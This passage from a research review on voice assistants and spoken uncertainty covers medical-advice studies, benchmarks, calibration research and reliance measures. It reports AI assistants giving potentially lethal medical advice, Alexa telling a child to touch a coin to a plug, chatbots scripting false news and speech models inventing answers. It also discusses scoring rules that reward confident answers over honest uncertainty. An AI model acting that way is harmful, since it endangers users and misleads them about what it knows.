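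People trusted the assistant less with higher-stakes tasks. After the imagined failures, they rated their trust in it at 3.3 out of 5 for playing a song, 2.3 for texting a colleague and 1.6 for transferring money. The participants were regular users, who are probably more forgiving than others, and their ratings of imagined events may not match what people do.

### Medical answers from Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

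*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory study of what people would do with the assistants' answers. Between December 2017 and February 2018, 54 adults tried Siri on an iPad, Alexa on an Echo Dot and Google Assistant on a Home Mini speaker. They did two tasks about medicines and one about an emergency with each assistant. For each task, they read a description of the situation, handed it back, and questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. The researchers then asked participants what they would do next.

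A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that each action could cause. Participants gave up or ran out of time in 226 of the 394 tasks with complete data.

| Assistant | Tasks | Participant chose an action | Could cause harm | Could cause death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 |
| All | 394 | 168 | 49 | 27 |

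Of the 168 actions that people chose, 29% could have caused harm and 16% could have caused death. Alexa led to few harmful actions, mainly because it rarely answered. Siri led to the most harmful actions, although it was the only assistant with a screen and participants trusted it most. They liked being able to read a transcript of their question and choose between web pages, but they often reached a dangerous conclusion even though the screen gave them a chance to check.

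These figures don't measure how often voice assistants harmed people, even in 2018, because the researchers deliberately wrote tasks that were too hard for the assistants and in which a mistake would be dangerous. The judges assumed the worst case, and participants described what they would do about someone else's illness. The count could also be too low, because the study treated giving up as harmless even though a bystander who spends five minutes questioning a voice assistant while someone can't breathe may do a great deal of harm.

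### Would a hedge, a question or a refusal have helped?

The individual cases are more useful today than the percentages. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases. In nine, the largest group, the participant left out part of the situation and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. The assistant needed to ask a question such as "Are you taking any other medicines?" A hedge would have helped little, because the assistant had its facts right.

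A confirmation question would also have helped with some misunderstandings. One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, and asked how many drinks were safe that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. Asking "Do you want me to set an alarm?" would have shown at once that Siri had misunderstood the question.

In another case, the participant had to help a man who had grabbed his chest and fallen. Siri garbled the first attempt, so the participant simplified the question to what to do "if a guy falls down" and got advice about falls. The simplified question left out the chest pain, which pointed to a possible heart attack. The assistant should have told the user to call an ambulance before asking anything else. That is hard to do from the simplified question alone, but the assistant could have kept the words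 it recognised from the first attempt.

Refusing doesn't always protect users either. A participant had to find out whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin, a blood thinner. Alexa defined each when asked, then answered a third request with "Sorry, I don't know that one." The participant decided, "I think it's safe to take," a guess that could have been fatal. A refusal can also tell the user what to do, as in "I can't tell whether those are safe together, so ask a pharmacist before you take any."

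Two of the 44 ignored a warning that came with misleading information, and another got a correct answer that was too long to follow by ear. Another participant asked whether Xanax and melatonin could be taken together. Google Assistant read out a muddled passage that mentioned an interaction but also said the combination reduced anxiety, and the participant took this as permission. Expressing doubt before the passage might have helped a little, but starting with "don't combine them until you've asked a pharmacist" would probably have helped more.

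### Testing a read-back and a disclaimer

*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) reports a later experiment that tested two of these remedies. Thirty-two people each read four scripted questions about medicines aloud to simulated assistants, which always gave potentially harmful advice. Before giving the advice, the assistant repeated the question, either correctly or with garbling based on real recognition errors. In half of the 128 trials, it ended with a disclaimer that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

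| What the participant heard | Would follow the advice | Would contact a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Correct read-back (64 trials) | 33 | – |
| Garbled read-back (64 trials) | 21 | – |
| Disclaimer (64 trials) | – | 19 |
| No disclaimer (64 trials) | – | 4 |

After a correct read-back, people said they would follow the harmful advice in 52% of trials, compared with 33% after a garbled one. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper's p value of 0.04 suggests, because the reported test statistic corresponds to a p value of about 0.08 on the usual two-sided test. The interviews also suggest that a correct read-back increased trust, with one participant saying of it, "The trust comes right there."

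Correctly repeating a user's question may make an assistant's false advice more convincing, because users assume that an assistant that heard them correctly will also give good advice. An assistant that repeats a medical question should state its doubt about the advice separately, for example, "You asked about ginseng with Coumadin. I'm not sure that's safe, so check with a pharmacist."

The disclaimer made people far more likely to say they would contact a health professional, though the paper doesn't report a matching fall in the number who would follow the advice. It takes about six seconds to say, and one participant found the answer more confusing with the extra information. Others expected to stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time. Similarly, Skitka's participants got no benefit from an aid that added "Verify" to every instruction. Bickmore and colleagues recommend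 saving warnings for questions where the user seems likely to act on the answer. Their participants heard only four answers each and had no other task, so the experiment can't show how soon a busy listener would start ignoring the warning.

### The coin and the plug

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl who had been doing physical challenges from a teacher on YouTube asked Alexa for another one, according to Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug*. Alexa said it had found something on the web, named the site, and told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. Doing so can cause electrocution, burns or a fire.

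The site was quoting the challenge to warn people about it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the text came from a January 2020 article for parents. Fatherly quotes the article as giving the instruction, then a sentence about the sparks, and then, in brackets, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" Alexa stopped before the warning. A reader of the article would have seen it within a second or two, but a child listening to a speaker had no sign that anything was missing.

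A hedge based on confidence would not have prevented this. Alexa had found a real challenge and described it accurately, so well-calibrated confidence that its words matched the source could have been close to 100%. It also used two phrases that normally show a speaker is not vouching for a claim, "I found on the web" and "according to", but to a child these could just as easily make the suggestion sound official.

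Asking the girl what sort of challenge she wanted might have worked, but by luck. She would probably have said something about exercise, and Alexa's search might then have turned up something harmless, but another child might have asked for something exciting. Restoring the warning would have been better, especially at the start, though reading out a dangerous stunt to a child is a bad idea even with a warning.

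Alexa should have withheld that suggestion and offered another, however reliable its source seemed. In terms of the earlier formula, the possible loss was a child's life, and the gain was a few minutes' fun that many safe challenges could have provided. To avoid such suggestions, an assistant has to check both whether an answer is true and what would happen if the user followed it.

The girl was unharmed. According to HotHardware's *Amazon Alexa Shockingly Issues Potentially Lethal Challenge To A 10-Year-Old*, her mother was nearby and said that her daughter was too smart to try it. Amazon first replied publicly by asking the mother for more details through a link. It later told the Washington Examiner that it "took swift action to fix" the error once it knew. The company learned of this case because a parent heard the answer and posted it on Twitter. A single case shows that the failure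 can happen, but not how many children heard something similar with no adult in the room.

### Dictated reports and farm advice

People also talk to machines at work when their hands or eyes are busy, and how safe this is depends largely on who can check the result. Bickmore and colleagues considered language software more suitable for clinicians than for patients, because clinicians can validate its output. For example, if dictation software drops the "no" from a radiologist's "no fracture", the sentence still reads smoothly but means the opposite of what the radiologist intended. The radiologist has seen the scan, however, and can catch the error when reading the report before signing it. Marking the places where the software had low confidence would make the error easier to find, provided that its confidence was low where the word was dropped.

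A farmer who phones a spoken advice service from a field is more like the cook. The farmer may have no text to read back and may be asking because the disease on the leaves is unfamiliar. Bickmore and colleagues' advice to confirm what the user has said before making a recommendation is useful here, since a wrong crop or product name could make the rest of the answer wrong. For a pesticide dose, the service can then send the farmer to the label on the container, which doesn't depend on the assistant's memory or the quality of the phone line. The service has no similar source to offer for a diagnosis based on a spoken description of brown spots. If several diseases fit and their treatments differ, it should pass the call to an agronomist, along with what the farmer has already said, so that no detail is lost the way the chest pain was.

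## Tests of what voice assistants say

Researchers learn of most failures in homes and fields only if someone notices and reports them. They can look for failures more systematically by asking several assistants the same questions and scoring the replies. Such tests are quick enough to keep up with new models. They can show whether an assistant expresses doubt when it should, but not whether a cook or driver would heed it, because nobody in the test has to act on the answers.

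### False news claims

In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+ for NewsGuard, which keeps a database of false claims in the news. They put 20 claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation to each assistant in three ways: a neutral question about whether the claim was true, a leading question that assumed it was true and asked how or why it had happened, and a request for a script that presented it as fact.

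| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question (20) | 1 false answer | 1 | 0 |
| Leading question (20) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Request for a false script (20) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| All prompts (60) | 13 | 14 | 0 |

These counts follow NewsGuard's chart, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. The opening of NewsGuard's own article swaps the two companies' script figures, but only the chart's figures add up to the totals.

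The neutral questions are the most relevant here because they resemble what a driver would ask after hearing a rumour and wanting to know if it is true. One false answer in 20 is fairly reassuring, but with so few questions the true rate could be from almost zero to 25%. Alexa+ gave no false answers, but its true rate could still be as high as 17%, so the neutral questions don't show that it is better than the others.

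People also ask leading questions unintentionally, such as when someone who believes a rumour asks why the rumoured event happened. The assistants did somewhat worse on these questions. Most of the failures in the totals came from requests for false scripts, but people who make those requests already know what they want to hear, so those results are more about misuse than uncertainty.

The audit tested only false claims and didn't count refusals as failures, so an assistant could have scored perfectly by refusing to discuss the news. Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, which is more useful than a refusal, but the audit didn't measure how often it rejects true stories. Amazon told Blachez and colleagues that Alexa+ draws on partners such as the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. That may explain its score, but none of the three companies discloses enough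 about its system for outsiders to check.

The scoring also had no category for a hedged answer. In one script, Gemini made a false claim about an immigration agent's training, which it said investigations had "reportedly uncovered." "Reportedly" is technically a hedge, but here it made the script sound more like real news. A test that only counted hedges would have counted it in Gemini's favor.

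### Recordings that don't contain the answer

A fairer test includes both questions the assistant should answer and questions it shouldn't. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) gave two systems recordings of short factual passages and asked written questions about them. The systems were the speech model Qwen2-Audio and the speech recogniser Whisper chained to a small language model.

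The researchers had recordings of 26 passages read by both a synthetic voice and humans, so they could ask the same 214 questions about each version. The recordings didn't contain the answers to 126 of these questions. The table shows how often the systems answered those 126 anyway, with and without a sentence in the prompt telling them to say if the information was missing.

| System | Invented answers, synthetic voice | Invented answers, human voices |
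|---|---|---|
| Chain, told to admit missing information | 11.1% | 65.9% |
| Chain, not told | 64.3% | 87.3% |
| Speech model, told to admit missing information | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Speech model, not told | 92.1% | 92.9% |

With the extra sentence, the chain invented 14 answers when the voice was synthetic and 83 when it was human. The language model, prompt and questions were the same, so the difference must come from the transcript. Synthetic speech is regular and easy to transcribe. With human readers, the recogniser made more mistakes, especially with names, turning "Monterey" into "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" into "Can Balik". The chain also got fewer of the answerable questions right with human readers (72%, compared with 86% for synthetic speech).

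Nesterenko and colleagues don't show exactly how a garbled transcript leads to an invented answer. A likely reason is that missing information is harder to notice in a text full of mistakes. If a question is about a person whose name isn't in a clean transcript, the recording probably didn't mention them. In a garbled transcript, a similar name might be the same person's name misspelled, and the language model may treat it as a match.

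The researchers' first test nearly misled them. It used only synthetic speech and included unanswerable questions written by a language model. The chain invented answers to just 2.5% of those, which suggested that a good transcript was enough for a model to decline when it should. The speech model invented answers to 17.5%, far fewer than when the unanswerable questions came from people who had tried to make them look answerable, but it also refused 62% of the questions it should have answered. A developer who tests an assistant with synthetic voices and unanswerable questions that are easy to spot may therefore greatly overestimate how often it will decline to answer when it should.

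The experiment also weakens the earlier suggestion that developers could generate several answers and have the assistant hedge when those answers disagree. The researchers sampled ten responses from the speech model to each unanswerable question. For 92% of the questions, the model either answered all ten times or declined all ten times. Disagreement among the samples predicted which questions the model would wrongly answer no better than chance.

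A small program that read the model's internal activity before the model replied did better. Given one question the model would answer and one it would decline, the program correctly distinguished them about 77% of the time. This method would suit voice products because it avoids the delay of generating extra answers. But the 77% figure comes from the best of 16 versions the researchers tried, and the model tended to decline only 25 of the 235 test questions.

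Both systems were small and older than the commercial assistants of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. The task was also more like asking about a voicemail than asking whether sauce is safe, because the evidence was audio and the question was written. In ordinary use, any speech recognition errors would be in the question instead, which could also hide that the assistant has no good answer.

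### Training models to write for the ear

Companies also train models to give answers that are easier to listen to. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) asked people to rate GPT-4's answers to 80 requests, either as text or as audio. They found the text and audio equally relevant, helpful and correct, but rated the audio lower for length, amount of information and ease of understanding. Nearly all the complaints about length were that answers were too long, which fits the trouble Norby's listeners had with long passages.

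Cho and colleagues tried two remedies. Using a prompt based on advice for radio journalists, they instructed models to use simple words and short sentences, avoid brackets and lists, and give only the first three to five steps of long instructions. They also collected 20,000 comparisons in which people listened to two answers and chose the better one, then trained two small models on those choices. Both remedies worked, and combining them worked best.

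The prompt alone cut GPT-4's average answer from 182 words to 37, or from about 73 seconds of speech to 15. That is much better for a driver, and the prompt does tell the model to keep key information. But the researchers measured success by listeners' preferences, word count, reading ease, sentence structure and the number of characters that can't be spoken. None of these measures would show whether the shorter answers left out a condition such as "only if the jar was sealed." Listeners may also prefer a shorter answer about food safety when they won't be eating the food.

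Later work has kept the same emphasis. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, scored spoken Japanese answers from 1 to 5. A wrong answer gets 1, an accurate answer in natural spoken Japanese gets 4, and one that also uses short sentences and conversational phrasing can get 5. The scale has no criterion for hedges or caveats, so a wrong answer gets 1 whether the assistant sounded certain or doubtful. Hedging a right answer makes it longer, which might lower its score by a point.

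The scale also gives 2 for excessive refusals, such as declining a harmless question. A right answer gets 5 and a wrong one gets 1, so if an honest "I don't know" also gets 2, answering scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. A model trained to maximise this score would answer the earlier question about chicken even when its chance of being right was just over 25%, although a plain answer was better than none only above 95%. Zhao and colleagues used the scale for testing rather than training, but developers tend to optimise what they measure.

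Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026), in *Ready to Speak*, took a more promising approach by scoring form and content separately. They trained models to write recipes and answer questions in a coffee shop without symbols, abbreviations or web addresses, and had another model judge whether the answers were correct and helpful. They criticise Cho and colleagues' comparisons for mixing form and content. With separate scores, a developer could see whether making answers easier to listen to had also made them less accurate.

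For the recipes, though, the judge compared each answer with a reference version that was already written for speech. If that version left out a caveat, the judge had no basis for marking down an answer that also left it out. Scoring conditions and warnings separately, against the original recipe, would fix this.

None of the three papers counts hedges before and after training, so the claim that such training removes them is still only a prediction. It is plausible because Moon's small models declined to answer less often when told to be brief.

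### EVA-Bench's rules on hedging

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a broad benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, addresses hedging directly but mostly treats it as a fault. It tested 12 voice systems on 213 simulated calls about flights, staff services and IT problems, with a synthetic-voice program playing the caller. Other models then judged the conversations, including whether each reply was concise enough to follow by ear.

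The instructions for judging conciseness list "hedging" alongside repetition and unnecessary wording. They also require the judge to accept extra words that the caller clearly needs in order to understand or act on the answer. A judge should therefore accept "only if the jar was sealed", but could easily see "probably" as filler when the caller has no way to check.

The penalty for a hedge is small. The judge rates each reply from 1 to 3, and the benchmark converts these ratings to 0, 0.5 and 1 and averages them. One hedge marked as a minor fault in an otherwise perfect ten-reply conversation would lower the score from 1 to 0.95. An assistant that received the same mark on every reply would score 0.5 and still pass, and fewer than 1% of conversations scored below that. The pass mark therefore puts almost no pressure on developers to remove hedges. Training a model on the raw score would create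 more pressure, since dropping a hedge could raise a reply's score from 0.5 to 1.

Other parts of the benchmark penalize leaving out some caveats. Under faithfulness, which covers sticking to the facts and the company's policies, an assistant loses marks if it fails to disclose a fee or to clarify an ambiguous request before making a change. It can also lose marks if a caller interrupts before it gives an important detail and it never goes back to it, as could happen with the cook who interrupts after "probably fine".

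The benchmark does not score whether an assistant sounds as sure as it should. The judge that listens to the audio checks names, codes and amounts, and is instructed to ignore filler words and slight differences in tone. An assistant could read out a doubtful answer in a confident voice without losing marks.

The systems that were best at timing their replies were often poor at faithfulness. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 0.83 for timing and 0.24 for faithfulness, while a chain built on GPT-5.4 scored 0.28 and 0.75. Speech-to-speech models broke policies in more conversations on average, but Bogavelli and colleagues note that these models also completed more conversations and so had more chances to break them. A user who judges assistants by how smoothly they talk could easily prefer a less reliable one.

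When the simulated caller had a French accent, the chains completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average, while none of the speech-to-speech models became significantly less accurate. With café noise, the chains dropped 10 points and the speech-to-speech models dropped four. In an earlier comparison with two open speech models, chains handled noise better, so the newer commercial models may have reversed that advantage. The accented callers also had synthetic voices, so the chains might do even worse with real people, as Nesterenko and colleagues' results suggest.

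### Summaries that lose their qualifiers

A summary can lose the original's uncertainty even if nobody asked for a confident answer. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested how well language models preserve uncertainty in medical text, where "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead to different treatment. Ordinary summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b preserved the original degree of uncertainty only 43% to 46% of the time. When the models changed it, they nearly always turned a hedged finding into a definite one.

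A prompt designed to guard against this raised the share preserved to between 56% and 63%. That is a worthwhile gain from a few extra instructions, but many changes remain that a listener can't detect. The models did worse at revising text than at summarising it, which the paper attributes to the heavier rewriting. Turning a written answer into natural speech is also a kind of revision, so voice products may be especially prone to these changes.

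Casual hedges may be the easiest to lose when text is shortened. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones were more likely to survive. OpenAI's 2025 rules recommended everyday hedges such as "I think", which also sound the most natural in speech.

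Keeping every qualifier isn't the solution, because a summary has to leave something out. Suppose a driver who expects to reach a holiday flat at 7:30 asks for a summary of this invented email from the owner:

> The heating should come on around five, and the wifi might be slow. Marta is probably putting the keys in the lockbox this afternoon. If she can't, they'll be at the shop on Mill Street, which closes at seven. There may be some milk in the fridge.

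Almost every sentence is hedged, but the keys are the only thing the driver can do anything useful about. The table shows three possible summaries, timed at 150 words a minute, and what happens if Marta didn't get to the flat.

| Summary | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your keys are in the lockbox, and the heating comes on at five." | 5 s | The driver arrives to an empty lockbox and a closed shop. |
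| "Your keys are probably in the lockbox." | 3 s | The driver has some doubt, but no reason to act before seven. |
| "Your keys are probably in the lockbox. If not, they're at the Mill Street shop until seven." | 7 s | The driver can ask the owner in time, or have someone collect the keys. |

The last summary takes less than two seconds longer than the first and leaves out the heating, wifi and milk. The assistant can decide which qualifiers to keep by asking whether each would change what the user does. By that test, it would keep the caveat about the shop and drop "might be slow".

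A scorer can also check for lost qualifiers. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a checklist for judging summaries with six questions about certainty, including one on whether the summary overstates a conclusion by leaving out words such as "may" or "suggests". Developers could use the same questions alongside a conciseness score to catch models that improve on one measure by getting worse on the other. They would still need to give most weight to qualifiers that affect what the user does, or the checklist would reward unnecessary ones.

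### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Preserving a model's hedges helps only if they are well calibrated. Among the models of mid-2026, calibration varies greatly with the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, on text questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was hidden among irrelevant material.

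In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Fable 5 was underconfident by about six points. Many models tested a month earlier were overconfident, some by nearly 30 points. This is progress, but a developer can't assume that a model calibrated on portraits will also be calibrated on questions about cooking times.

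A good average can also hide a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to identify which of several answers a teenager had written. Fable 5's confidence correlated only weakly with whether it was right (0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol's had essentially no correlation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong (−0.14). The task is odd and difficult, so the models may not be equally bad at judging everyday answers. But an assistant with this pattern would hedge on wrong answers about as often as on right ones.

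*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of measuring a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities that models assigned internally to their answers were best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, confidence stated in words, and confidence stated as a number. This ranking is another reason for a voice assistant to say "probably" instead of "85%", though users don't hear the internal probabilities. Models were also better calibrated in English than in the other languages.

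Models seem to use that internal signal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four older models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let them decline to answer. The models' internal confidence strongly predicted when they declined. To test whether confidence was a cause, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. It declined less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

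Kumaran and colleagues' models also followed instructions to decline to answer when their confidence was below a stated level. Such instructions had almost no effect on Moon's small models. Kumaran and colleagues used larger models and a prompt that told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and then compare it with the threshold. The model size, the prompt or the types of question may explain the different results.

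These calibration tests all used text or images. The voice tests didn't measure calibration, since NewsGuard and EVA-Bench didn't compare confidence with accuracy and Nesterenko and colleagues didn't ask for confidence. Calibration may well be worse by voice, because mishearings lower a model's accuracy without lowering the confidence it states.

Voice assistants also have to reply quickly, which favors small, fast models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 text questions, found that calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning. The worst-calibrated model it highlights, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is small and fast. Newer models weren't always better calibrated, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, so developers who upgrade an assistant to improve its accuracy have to test its confidence again.

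## How to measure whether spoken uncertainty helps

A well-calibrated assistant may still not help its users make better decisions. To find out whether its spoken uncertainty helps, researchers have to give listeners answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong, then record what the listeners do.

### Why ratings of trust and helpfulness mislead

Asking people whether an assistant was helpful is easy, and it can reveal a large difference. In González and colleagues' study, only half of the listeners who heard bare answers said the responses helped, far fewer than in the other groups. But the ratings did not reflect the smaller differences in accuracy between the other spoken versions, and a developer choosing between two reasonable designs needs to detect differences like these.

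Trust can be an even worse guide to behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl et al., 2023) describes someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A driver with a few seconds to choose a lane may also follow directions they distrust. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik et al., 2023) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

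### What to record instead

Researchers should separately record how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, because a hedge can lower both. They should count an answer as accepted only when someone acts on it, for example by taking the exit or using the jar, since people may say they believe an answer and then check it anyway.

The two rates can then go into a cost-weighted outcome. In the earlier notation, with A_right and A_wrong for the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept,

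average outcome = pG × A_right − (1 − p)L × A_wrong − cost of listening and checking.

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and people accept its answers about chicken at the rates implied by the Norby experiment. Before subtracting the last term, the outcome would be 0.09 with the evidence sentence and −0.11 with only the confidence figure. For the tarragon substitute, the outcomes would be 0.75 and 0.67, but people who accepted every answer would get 0.85.

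When people don't follow a caveat, developers need to know whether they heard it. A cook who remembers hearing "only if the jar was sealed" but ignores it may need a clearer reason, while one who never heard it may need the caveat earlier in the sentence. Researchers should ask about the caveat only after the cook has acted, because asking earlier would remind the cook of it. They should also ask some people who were given no caveat, to see how many claim to remember one.

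The time people take to decide is more informative if researchers separate listening from thinking. The evidence sentence added 15 seconds for Norby's listeners, but only 1.6 seconds remained after González and colleagues subtracted the length of the audio. Shortening the sentence would therefore save more time than making it easier to judge.

Finally, researchers have to measure performance on whatever else the user is doing while listening, such as missed signals on a detection response task (DRT) or how often a pan burns. People can maintain performance on one task at the expense of the other, so a hedge that improves decisions about answers may still leave a driver worse off overall.

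### Better judgement or more willingness to accept

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from a general readiness to accept. It assumes that each answer seems more or less convincing, and that a listener accepts any answer above some threshold. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the threshold. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the usual formulas, which in this notation are

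d′ = z(A_right) − z(A_wrong)

c = −[z(A_right) + z(A_wrong)] / 2.

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means they lean towards accepting.

González and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Because half of Norby's answers were right, those two figures determine the third. For the evidence sentence,

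A_right = 2 × 0.756 − (1 − 0.34) = 0.852.

| What listeners heard | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 76% | 40% | 0.97 | −0.23 |
| Answer, confidence and one sentence | 85% | 34% | 1.46 | −0.32 |

The calculated acceptance rates agree with the paper's finding that the sentence significantly increased acceptance of right answers. Most of the benefit came from listeners getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the sentence had only made them more willing to accept answers, raising acceptance of right answers to 85% would have raised acceptance of wrong ones to about 53%. Instead, acceptance of wrong answers fell to 34%.

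These d′ values are calculated from group averages, so they can differ from the average of individual listeners' d′ values. For example, a trusting listener who accepts 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2, and so does a wary listener who accepts 50% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only about 1.3. Researchers with the original data should therefore model individual listeners and questions.

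The best threshold depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for people who correct errors in AI-assisted work. Turned around to describe accepting answers, it tells a listener to accept when an answer this convincing is at least β times as likely to come from a right answer as from a wrong one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (L / G).

When p = 0.9, β is 2.2 for the chicken and 0.06 for the tarragon. A listener with a d′ of 1.46 should accept about 57% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones about chicken. For tarragon, the same listener should accept over 99% of right answers and 89% of wrong ones. It makes sense for this listener to accept most wrong answers about tarragon, because rejecting more of them would also mean rejecting too many good substitutes.

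The same analysis supports the earlier interpretation of Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions. Calculated from their published rates, d′ was 0.66 for people who had answered questions and 0.56 for those who hadn't, while c was −0.38 and 0, respectively.

*Re-examining the bad news game* reanalyzes studies of an online game that teaches people to spot fake news. In all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to reject headlines without making them better at telling true from false. An experimenter who counted only the false headlines players rejected would have concluded that the game worked.

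It isn't clear which of the two quantities changes when people are busy. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurrying people lowered their d′ for news headlines from 1.44 to 1.17 without changing their readiness to accept. Puebla and colleagues had 634 people, mostly students, remember a five-digit number while judging COVID-19 headlines. This slowed their judgements and made them worse at recalling the number, but didn't make them accept more false headlines. Both experiments used written headlines, and holding a number in mind is very different from watching traffic. These results are a good reason to measure the effect of driving directly rather than assume it makes people more gullible.

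### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Counting acceptances alone measures this poorly, because a cook who already thought the sauce was safe may accept "It's fine" without relying on the assistant at all. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before giving them the advice, then let them revise it. They calculate two shares:

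- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, how often did the person switch to the advice?
- Relative self-reliance: when the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, how often did the person keep the first answer?

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for their own answer first. This is harder to justify for a voice assistant, because drivers usually ask when they don't know the answer, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to a first guess. A separate group could answer without the assistant to show what people already know, but this wouldn't show what any one driver who used the assistant would have guessed.

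The second share is especially hard to measure at realistic error rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the user's first answer agrees with the advice. If five of the assistant's 100 answers are wrong and the user starts with the right answer half the time, researchers can measure self-reliance on only two or three of the 100.

When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the AI's answer. A driver who expects a trip to take 30 minutes, hears 50 from the AI and allows 45 has moved three quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75. Comparing weights would show whether "about 50, but I'm not sure" influences drivers less than "50", even if both change their plans, but not whether drivers were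 right to move towards the AI's answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why the separate rates matter. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with written advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each verdict. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group rates.

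| Measure | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.56 |

The fuller display seemed to improve decisions by five points, mostly because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. They caught fewer of its errors and were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. Both groups did worse than if they had followed every verdict, which would have made them right 75% of the time. If half the advice had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the two groups would have made nearly the same share of correct decisions (55.8% and 56.4%). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the general rule that taking more advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce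 it when the person is more accurate.

Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour mainly when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, people overrode 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the verdicts were not shown. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy. A voice assistant that says "two sources agree" could likewise lead people to accept a wrong answer if both sources copied the same mistake.

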